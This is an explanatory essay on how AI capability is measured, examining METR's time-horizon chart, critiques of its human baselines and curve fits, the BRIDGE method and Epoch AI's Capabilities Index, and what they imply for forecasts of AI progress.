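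By then the best models were close to the limit of what the suite could measure, since it had no task longer than 30 hours. In May, METR could say only that the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. At that point it had published no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. METR tells readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models, because it lacks the staff to test every release.

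The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues extended the range of tasks by adding much longer ones. Faisal (2026), drawing on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon doubled about every 3.6 months, or grew tenfold a year. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra has reached the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026.

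The new and old suites show a fairly similar recent pace. Version 1.1 put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, and a 40-hour week is 7.5 times as long, or 2.9 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that increase would take ten and a half months, close to the eleven months between METR's first published figure for Opus 4.5 and the update. The comparison is rough because it combines two suites and one of the horizons is a rounded figure from the press.

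Press coverage has confused the versions. Newsroom America and Faisal both say the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the main result in March 2025 was seven months. Four months is closer to what version 1.1 gave for models since 2023. A reader who compares that newer result with four months instead of seven would think the pace had barely changed rather than nearly doubled.

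### How much depends on a few tasks

During 2025, the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to more than four. Only 14 tasks in the original suite were between one and four hours long, so passing one or two more of them could noticeably lengthen a leading model's horizon. The subjects of the HCAST tasks were also public, and many of the tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems. Even a developer with no interest in METR's chart could train a model on similar tasks and raise its horizon without making it better at long tasks in general.

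The mix of tasks can matter a lot, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. The model succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet its measured horizon was just under an hour. It had failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and one critic suspected that Anthropic had held back on training in cybersecurity because the skill is dangerous. If so, METR's estimate partly reflected Anthropic's safety policy.

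These objections weaken the individual horizons and the evidence for acceleration in 2025 more than they weaken the long-run trend. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours since 2019, and a few misleading tasks near one end of that range can't produce that much growth. The relation between task length and success also holds without the very short SWAA tasks. Average success still falls at almost the same rate with each doubling of length, but task length explains only about half of the variation in success between tasks, compared with 83% when SWAA is included.

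In a note for METR, Barry tested how much the choice of tasks and curves affects the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in March 2026. Its horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes with all the tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes without those whose full text is public, about 15% of the suite. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Almost all of Opus 4.6's drop of nearly five hours came from the five problems in RE-Bench, where it had made large gains on Opus 4.5. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thinks the results are genuine because Opus 4.6 does well on this type of problem elsewhere.

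Because of the curve's shape, better results can shorten a model's time horizon. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under METR's formula, a strong model should almost never fail a very short task. When a model does fail some, the fitted curve has to be flatter, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper and reach 50% at a shorter task length. METR's estimate of how Opus 4.6 handles day-long tasks therefore depended partly on its failures on very short ones.

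Barry also tried other curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and some that follow the data without a fixed formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by as much as 100%. Barry compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it from the others. METR's own formula predicted best when it used a single slope *β* for all models. With a shared slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the two can't show different trends.

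A 35% reduction in the time horizon is about 0.6 of a doubling, so if horizons double every four months, a forecaster who used the lower figure would expect models to reach any given horizon only about two and a half months later. Barry thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve, often a factor of two in either direction. METR's published intervals already include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but only for tasks of the kind it has chosen.

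### Equal ratios and unequal steps

Nguyen and Fithian questioned a different part of the formula, its assumption that every doubling of human time adds equally to the difficulty for AI. They replaced log₂(*t*) with a flexible curve *f* that can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others, and that is the same for every model:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × *f*(log₂(*t*))

Task difficulty barely rises between lengths of about 2 and 30 minutes, so horizons in that range exaggerate the differences between models. A model with a 15-minute horizon is nearly two doublings ahead of one with a 4-minute horizon on METR's chart. But the two differ only slightly in ability, so their success rates are close on tasks of every length.

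They also built a fuller version in which each task has its own difficulty and tasks in the same family resemble one another. They compared the methods by predicting results on task families held out of the fitting. Both their versions did better than a shared-slope form of METR's formula on all 12 measures of accuracy, which differed in how they scored errors and weighted tasks. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. Some of these models' new horizons were outside METR's 95% intervals. The methods gave nearly the same horizons for the strongest models.

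The reanalysis also gave METR's chart unexpected support. Besides horizons, the method gives each model a unitless ability score, *α*. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores to METR's scale, the results almost matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). Their own horizons were further from METR's. METR's figures may therefore be a good measure of ability on this suite even where they are a poor measure of time. In the middle of the range, a forecaster could trust METR's figures for how far one model is ahead of another, but not for the horizons in minutes.

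This matters for the longer tasks in the November update because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with task length beyond 30 hours. Another flat stretch between, say, one week and one month would look like a sudden acceleration on the chart, and a steep stretch would look like a slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially so far. METR fits each horizon without using the model's release date, so the steady growth is a finding that the formula doesn't guarantee.

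### Exponential growth or an S-curve

Steady doubling so far could still be the early part of a curve that levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data support this possibility about as well as continued exponential growth. The paper fits an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes per month peaks, was June 6, 2025.

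The S-curve came much closer to the measured horizons than METR's line, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They measured the error in minutes, while METR's line minimizes it in logarithms. An error of 20% is 34 minutes for a model with a horizon of 170 minutes, but only one minute for a model with a horizon of five. Squaring makes the first error over 1,000 times as important as the second. The last few models therefore largely determine the S-curve, while the early models, the main evidence for a long exponential trend, hardly affect it.

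Later models have exceeded the maximum this S-curve implies. Its inflection point is in June 2025, when the leading model on METR's chart was OpenAI's o3, with a time horizon of about an hour and a half. An S-curve is at half its maximum at the inflection point, so the maximum should be somewhere between three and four hours. METR put Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours in December 2025, and the whole 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is above five.

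Ge and colleagues made a second proposal that better explains why growth might stop. They treated a model's horizon as the product of two S-curves. One represents the base model, which improved as developers used more data and larger models. The other represents reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps, which developers began to train directly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. They proved that a product of several such curves looks exponential for as long as new ones keep starting, then levels off. They estimated the inflection point at November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. On an S-curve, the percentage growth rate has halved by the inflection point, so METR's doubling time should probably have lengthened by autumn 2026, but the November update found no such break.

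These failed dates don't refute Ge and colleagues' more general argument. If past growth came from one breakthrough taking over from another, it will continue only if there are more breakthroughs, and the fitted line contains no information about whether there will be. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts are.

METR defends the exponential on two grounds. For models from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line in minutes or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR also sees no sign of a slowdown, and argues that without one, small changes in the data can give an S-curve very different maximums. This is a good reason not to publish an estimated maximum, but it doesn't show that no maximum exists.

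Time horizons could also grow faster than exponentially. Kwa, writing for METR, finds some merit in the argument that an AI able to do any intellectual work would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. The AI Futures timelines model, a forecast that uses METR's data, has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling becomes. According to Kwa, changing this setting alone can shift the model's predicted date for a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to determine the right value.

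In January 2026, Kwa still stood by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and by the paper's extrapolation to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. One month is two doublings from the November figure of about 40 hours, so models would reach it in mid-2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or in early 2028 if it doubles every seven. METR would then have to decide what counts as a month-long task. People usually do such work together and get feedback from a manager along the way, but the tasks Kwa was writing about were all self-contained and involved no exchanges with a person. Kwa concluded that for very long horizons there is no right answer to whether the AI should get the same feedback as an employee or do the whole job alone.

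## Whose working time is the yardstick?

METR expresses a model's ability in hours of human work, so it has to find out how long people take to do its tasks. It hires contractors to attempt the tasks and calls each timed attempt a baseline. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used over 800 baselines totaling 2,529 hours.

### The contractors

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's account of how it found and paid the contractors who attempted the HCAST tasks. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. In total, 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each. They earned $50 to $100 an hour plus two possible bonuses. Anyone who completed a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time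 all the contractors spent on it. The fastest person also received their full hourly rate multiplied by that average.

Contractors generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. But the contractors lack the knowledge an employee builds up on the job. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

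METR also tested models on a small set of real repairs to its own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these repairs as the engineers who maintain the code. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times did. If the same ratios applied to METR's test tasks, a five-hour horizon would equal 17 minutes to an hour of a maintainer's time. That is a difference of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, models would reach any given horizon 16 to 29 months later if METR timed maintainers instead.

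*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that METR should have used the times of a project's maintainers, because most programmers know the code they work on. METR instead designed tasks that need little background, which is fairer to contractors but makes the tasks less like ordinary programming. Whose time to use depends on what the figures are for. A company deciding between an AI and a freelancer can use METR's figures fairly directly, but one that wants to replace an experienced engineer needs the maintainers' times.

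### Successes and failures

METR averages the times of successful attempts at a task with the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* values. This gives less weight to one very slow person than the ordinary average does. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours, or 25% more. METR thinks its averages would rise by roughly that percentage if it switched to the ordinary average.

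Now suppose a third person gives up after eight hours. METR leaves that attempt out, so the task still counts as two hours long. If the person had succeeded at eight hours, the mean would have been 3.2 hours, and it would have been higher if they had needed more time.

Failures like this were common in the original study, where people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the very short SWAA tasks but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones. In a January note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa explained that contractors often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Kwa acknowledged that treating an eight-hour failure as evidence that a task takes longer than eight hours would increase the measured lengths.

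abstractapplic (2025), who contributed one task to HCAST, was less comfortable with this in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. Contractors could drop tasks when they were getting nowhere, and most attempts effectively ended at eight hours. Someone who would have needed 12 hours therefore never entered the average. On a hard task, the average may come only from the people who found it easiest.

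The contractors' failed attempts can also help measure human reliability. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits a success curve to all the contractors' attempts and defines a model's horizon as the task length at which the model's curve crosses the contractors' curve. Up to that length, the model is more reliable than the people. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's over the same period. It can grow this fast because, when the two curves have similar slopes, a small improvement in the model moves the crossing point a long way. But if many contractors quit or ran out of time, their curve understates human reliability, and models will seem to overtake people earlier than they really do.

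For its RE-Bench research problems, METR instead sets the length of every task at eight hours. To pass, a model must reach the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

### Tasks without measured times

In version 1.1 of the suite, METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks (about 66 of 228), according to Nguyen and Fithian. For some of these, too few people had succeeded. METR instead used experts' estimates or times from quality-assurance tests. In the original study, only 12% of the tasks (21 of 169) lacked baselines.

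The gap is widest among the longest tasks. METR had measured times for 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the first version, but for only 5 of 31 in version 1.1.

Cost is a large part of the reason. At HCAST's hourly rates, four attempts at a 40-hour task would cost $8,000 to $16,000 before bonuses, and if half of them failed, METR would have only two completion times to average. Four attempts at a task that takes a working month would cost $33,000 to $67,000. METR would also have to find people willing to spend a month on a test.

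The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks in this expensive range, and its appendix covers both difficulty estimation and baselining. According to Newsroom America, METR estimated that the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. A horizon of about a working week therefore depends at least partly on someone's judgment of how long people would need.

Mistakes in such judgments affect the newest models most, because their horizons depend on the longest tasks. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, has pointed out that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if it systematically over- or underestimates the length of long tasks. Suppose its estimates put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes when it should have been 160, but didn't affect earlier models' horizons. The table uses METR's published horizons to show how much correcting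 this error would lengthen the doubling time, depending on where the trend begins.

| First model in the trend | Its horizon | Doublings to 320 minutes | Doublings to 160 minutes | Rise in doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | 13.2 | 12.2 | 8% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 6.5 | 5.5 | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes | 2.4 | 1.4 | 71% |

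A twofold error in the human working times for the longest tasks would hardly change the trend since 2019, but it could explain much of the apparent acceleration in 2025.

### Witkin's case against the chart

Witkin considers the data on human completion times so poor that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the chart. One complaint is that the sample is too small. The original study had 286 successful attempts at the 82 longer tasks with baselines, or about three and a half per task, and many were by the same people. Witkin adds that contractors from METR employees' networks can't represent all software engineers, let alone "humans", the word METR has used in its summaries.

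The sample is too small and narrow to show how long a typical programmer would take. But METR's technical claim is more modest, since METR says it timed skilled professionals who had little context. Witkin's objection is stronger against the short public summaries, which omit these details.

Witkin also thinks that hourly pay rewarded people for working slowly. A contractor on $80 an hour who finishes a task in its average time of four hours earns $320 in wages and a $160 completion bonus, or $120 an hour. Stretching the work to five hours raises the total from $480 to $560 but lowers the hourly return to $112, so going slowly makes sense only if the contractor has no better use for the extra hour. The fastest person gets another $320, although Witkin notes that most people can't expect to win it. The scheme probably slowed some people down, but it is hard to tell how much without timing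 a second group on different pay terms.

METR did not comment on the essay before publication, but it has answered several of these points elsewhere. It says its times are probably too long for experts, because its contractors know less about each task than professionals doing similar work. Kwa acknowledges in his note that top engineers would be faster and that other reasonable conventions could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. Kwa considered it most important to treat all the tasks consistently, since the paper was mainly about the growth rate.

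The researchers also tested how random timing errors would affect the date when they expected a one-month horizon. They multiplied each task's length by a random factor based on the actual spread of human times, and repeated this 10,000 times. The date changed little, because independent errors mostly cancel out, as they do in compute estimates.

Witkin objects that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact, and he expects proper intervals for those times to be enormous. On November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that included this uncertainty in the estimates of the models' horizons, which made the horizons' intervals only 14% wider. Those intervals were already wide because METR has few long tasks, so random errors in timing people added little.

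ErnestScribbler tested the effect of errors that all go in the same direction by assuming that every time was off by the typical spread between people attempting the same task. This is roughly what would happen if METR had hired only unusually slow or only unusually fast people. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, much more than they did when failed attempts counted, but the doubling time again hardly changed.

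### Errors that move the line and errors that tilt it

The doubling time is so stable because an error of the same factor on every task shifts the trend line without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 shifts it by 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at seven months per doubling. A forecaster who used the wrong group of people would be early or late by that much, but would have the right growth rate.

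The slope changes if the error depends on the length of the task. A simple way to describe this is

measured length = *c* × (true length)^*k*

Taking logarithms gives log₂(*c*) + *k* × log₂(true length), so *c* shifts the line and *k* stretches or compresses the scale. The true doubling time is *k* times the measured doubling time.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, *k* is below 1 and AI is improving faster than the chart shows. If measured times fell by another 10% relative to true times with each tenfold rise in task length, a measured doubling time of seven months would really be 6.7 months. If they fell by another 50%, it would really be 4.9 months. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

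Witkin suspects an error in the opposite direction. A specialist can't save much time on a task that takes anyone seconds, but could save hours on a long one. METR's contractors often worked outside their specialties, so its times for long tasks may be much longer than the right experts would need. That would make *k* greater than 1 and progress slower than it appears.

The effect would have to be very large to change the long-run trend much. Kwa notes that the lengths of METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or four tenfold steps. If contractors' times doubled relative to specialists' at each step, the longest tasks would look 16 times too long compared with the shortest. Even then, the true doubling time would be about nine months instead of the measured seven. A 16-fold gap is near the top of the range METR found between contractors and its own maintainers. Even if Witkin is right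 about the contractors, horizons would still have grown exponentially since 2019, only somewhat more slowly.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, uses annotators' estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. In its original paper, METR used those estimates and found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. It also found that the annotators had underestimated how long contractors would take, mainly on the easiest repairs, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and the trend line too steep. The choice between estimated and measured times may therefore have had a large effect on the growth rate.

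That also weakens a common defense of METR's chart, that other benchmarks show similar trends. In a reply at Transformer, Witkin noted that annotators also guessed many of the task times for those benchmarks, so the agreement could partly reflect shared errors.

### Human times without new human workers

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid timing people for each new benchmark. The method infers a task's difficulty from which models pass it, then converts that into an estimate of how long a person would take.

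The method uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Each model has an ability *θ*. Each task has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If *p* is the chance of success, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* × (*θ* − *b*)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of completing it. The researchers fitted this formula to results from several benchmarks, although these results covered only 51% of the possible model-task pairs. The difficulty estimates barely changed when the researchers removed half of the results.

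These difficulties have no natural unit, so Liu and colleagues related them to the human times for METR's original tasks. They plotted the two against each other, with time on a logarithmic scale, and fitted a straight line that explained 81% of the variation. Each one-point increase in difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, so they could assign a time to any task with an estimated difficulty.

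BRIDGE checked its predictions on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contest problems for which the organizers had recorded how long the first person or team took to solve each one. Among problems that at least one model had solved, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded time. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions matched the annotators' time ranges better than guesses by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did. Applied to the best models over time, BRIDGE gave a doubling time of about six months.

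This result is only partly independent of METR's, though Liu and colleagues regard it as independent validation. They estimated ability from a wider range of tests, which might not have shown steady growth. But their conversion of ability into hours relies entirely on METR's contractors, so any error that makes METR's times rise too fast or too slowly with difficulty would also distort BRIDGE's trend. For example, if each added unit of difficulty multiplied human time by 2 instead of 2.26, the same improvement in ability would give a doubling time of about seven months.

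The conversion also assumes that tasks which are equally hard for models take people about equally long. That assumption already fails between about 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch. Training could further weaken the link between difficulty for models and human time. If developers trained models on a certain kind of ten-hour task until most models passed it, BRIDGE would classify it as a short task, though people would still need ten hours. Measuring how long people take would reveal this discrepancy, which BRIDGE's difficulty estimate would hide.

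BRIDGE is also least useful for very long tasks, which are where METR most needs help. Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved because they can't reliably estimate how hard those tasks are. They would have the same trouble with a month-long task that every current model fails. Once models begin to pass it, BRIDGE could estimate its length in hours, but only by extending a line fitted to tasks of at most 30 hours. The estimate would be in units of human time even if nobody had ever done the task.

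## How does Epoch AI combine many benchmarks into one index?

Epoch AI used nearly the same mathematics as BRIDGE for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but the index scores each model in points rather than hours, so Epoch AI can include tests that have no human completion times.

The index needs many benchmarks because each one is useful for only a short time. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. GPT-2 and the original GPT would both score zero on FrontierMath, so it can't show that GPT-2 was better. WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, can't separate OpenAI's o1 from its successor o3, because both would get almost everything right. No single benchmark covers the whole range from GPT-3 to the models of late 2026.

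### Joining old tests to new ones

Ho and colleagues joined the tests through models that had taken more than one of them. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α* × (*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which measures how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The log-odds of a score equal *α* × (*C* − *D*), which is the formula BRIDGE uses. Ho and colleagues apply it to a model's average score on a whole benchmark instead of its chance of passing one task, because many benchmarks have no public results for individual questions.

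Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of zero. Only one model has taken both.

| Model | Score on easy test | Score on hard test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Shared | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Newer | not tested | 50% | 4 |

The shared model's 88% on the easy test corresponds to log-odds of 2, so its ability is 2. Its 12% on the hard test corresponds to log-odds of −2, so that test's difficulty is two units above the model's ability, or 4. The newer model scores 50% on the hard test, so its ability equals the test's difficulty, 4. The calculation places the older and newer models four units apart, even though they have no test in common. It also predicts that the older model would score about 2% on the hard test, which anyone with access to the model could check.

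The gap between the older and newer models depends on the tests' slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, the gap would be three units, and with a slope of 0.5 it would be six. Working out the hard test's slope requires a second model that took both tests. If that model scores 95% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one, its ability is about 3. That is one unit higher than the first shared model's ability, and its log-odds on the hard test are also one higher, so the slope is 1.

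Small errors matter most at the ends of the curve, where scores are close to 0% or 100%. One extra percentage point raises a model's estimated ability by 0.04 units if it scores 50%, but by 0.23 units if it scores 95%. The models that connect an old test to a new one often score near the top of the old test and near the bottom of the new one, so a few faulty questions could shift the estimated abilities of a whole generation of models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* partially guards against this by requiring a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get into the index.

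Slopes differ a great deal between benchmarks. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the current scale. A model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that would take two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI.

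Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes whose predicted scores came closest to the actual ones. The calculation used neither release dates nor training compute, but the leading models' estimated abilities still rose in nearly a straight line over time. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41. Epoch AI has also switched to a Bayesian method, which gives each model a range of plausible scores.

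### What Epoch AI chooses

Scores depend only on *α* × (*C* − *D*), so Epoch AI could add the same number to every ability and difficulty without changing any prediction. It could also double them all and halve the slopes. The scale's zero and unit are therefore a matter of choice. The 2025 paper gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model with 174 points is ahead of GPT-5 by 1.2 times the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It isn't 16% better than GPT-5, because the zero is arbitrary.

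This choice is harmless because it doesn't affect comparisons between gaps, but the choice of benchmarks matters. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. It leaves out those that rank models by head-to-head contests, because the formula requires scores between 0% and 100%. Ho and colleagues thought their collection probably leaned toward mathematics and reasoning. They also noted that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions and answers stayed the same.

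The mix of benchmarks matters because models are better at some things than others, which a single number can't show. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Lee, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics alone, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. An index with more programming tests could have put Fable 5.1 first. Ho and colleagues found a similar split among earlier models. Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified and fall short on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

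Epoch AI's index combines results from its own tests, independent leaderboards and, for many of the older benchmarks, developers' own reports. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their flattering results, and relies on its own tests and the leaderboards to limit this bias. It can't fully correct for developers who train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that this practice is more common among models with downloadable weights, so the index may make those models look closer to the best closed models than they are.

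*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used an index based almost entirely on developers' own figures. On that index, the gain from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 was 46% as large as the gain from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, compared with 32% on Epoch AI's index. The two indices also use different benchmarks, so inflated scores from developers may explain only part of the gap. Donahue cites earlier research that found developers' scores were 1.13 percentage points too high on average. That error is small for a model scoring 50% but matters more for one scoring 95%.

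### The record and the trend

In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that had set a record on the index when released, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The line rose 14 points a year. A separate line through ten record-setting models without reasoning training, starting with GPT-4, rose 6 points a year. A single line covering both groups, from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, would rise about 11 points a year.

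Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and Epoch AI gave it a record score of 174 in its newsletter two days later. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score by November 17, when Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The September trend line had predicted 168 for that week, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored six points above that prediction, at the top of the range and about five months ahead at the earlier pace.

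Part of that lead could come from a change in the index. Lee had put GPT-6 Astra at 166, but the November newsletter listed it at 169. Epoch AI recalculates all scores together when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. This three-point change is half the size of Fable 5.2's lead over the September line.

Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on how analysts look for a break in the trend. Ho and colleagues had a computer choose the date of the break and found that progress became 1.95 times as fast around April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models. When they tested the method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time. In September 2026, Epoch AI instead divided the models by whether they had reasoning training and fitted a line to each group. This method assumes that reasoning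 training is the right way to divide them.

### Are all points the same size?

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also compares the index to an IQ test, but equal gaps between IQ scores are equal only by definition. Test designers traditionally rank people by their results, then assign scores so that the ranks fit a bell curve with an average of 100. Nobody has measured whether the step from 85 to 100 reflects the same difference in intelligence as the step from 130 to 145.

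The ECI's intervals come from the S-shaped curve in a similar way. In the toy example, a rise from 50% to 88% on one test is worth two units, and so is a rise from 88% to 98%. If Epoch AI used the cumulative bell curve, another common S-shape, the second rise would be about a fifth smaller than the first. Anyone could stretch part of the ability scale and bend every benchmark's curve to match without changing the predicted scores. The scale has definite intervals only because Epoch AI assumes that all the curves have one particular shape.

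A different standard curve probably wouldn't remove the apparent acceleration. The upper part of the scale would have to shrink by more than half to bring 14 points a year back down to 6. Real benchmarks may have less regular curves, but they would remove the acceleration only if they were irregular in the same direction.

A more serious problem is that the mix of benchmarks has changed. More than half of those in the 2025 paper came out in 2024 or 2025, and only one dates from 2023. Many of the older ones test reading, common sense and general knowledge, while the newer ones include more programming, advanced mathematics and work with tools. Developers train reasoning models on similar problems. The newer tests may therefore tilt the index toward the abilities that improved fastest, so it would rise faster even if other abilities kept improving at their old pace. The slopes can correct for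 a test that separates models more sharply, but not for a change in which abilities the tests measure.

METR's suite similarly measures early models with the very short SWAA tasks and later ones with the longer HCAST tasks. Both organizations therefore began to rely on longer reasoning and programming problems while developers were training models to solve them. Ho and colleagues regarded the acceleration they found as consistent with the one METR found, in which the doubling time shortened from seven months to four. But the same shift in tests and training could have steepened both trends, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

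The index has predictive power. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation in models' results on average, although those results had also gone into the index. METR's time horizons provide a stricter test because they are not part of the index. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models METR had tested, then used it to predict the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation in the remaining models' horizons. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, explained 75% on its own, and the median for 18 individual benchmarks was 62%. Some of this predictive power is to be expected, since newer models do better on almost everything.

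The order of models is more reliable than the distances between them. Changing the curve can widen a gap, but it can't rank a model below one it beats on every test. The results also stayed very similar when Ho and colleagues changed how many benchmark scores a model needed to be included. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-4's 90% range was 121 to 130, far below GPT-5's 150. The order is much less certain among the leading models. Claude Fable 5 had 162.5 points, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 and Claude Opus 5 161.6, and all three ranges ran from about 159 to 165.

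### From points to hours

Points have no meaning outside the index. As Nguyen and Fithian observe, Epoch AI can combine so many benchmarks because it doesn't tie ability to an outside unit, but the result is harder to interpret. Forecasters often solve this by converting points into METR's hours. Ho and colleagues' formula, with the horizon in minutes and ability on their original scale, is

time horizon = e^(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

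GPT-5's ability score of 2.65 corresponds to a time horizon of about three hours. At launch, Epoch AI found that five points on the current scale roughly equaled one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. A straight line in points is an exponential curve in hours, so the same progress can look steady or explosive depending on which unit is charted.

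Ho and colleagues used the formula to forecast three years ahead. They expected models to reach an ability of about 4.4 by October 2028 and reported a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives about 1,900 hours for an ability of 4.4, which is 11 calendar weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. Anyone who reads the 17 weeks as working weeks would expect models to handle about four months of human work, but the formula implies most of a year.

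The forecast assumes that ability will keep rising at the same rate and that the relation between ability and hours will hold for tasks hundreds of times longer than the best models could do at the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that this relation has a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. The relation would change if there were another flat stretch beyond 30 hours, where conversions for the newest models now fall.

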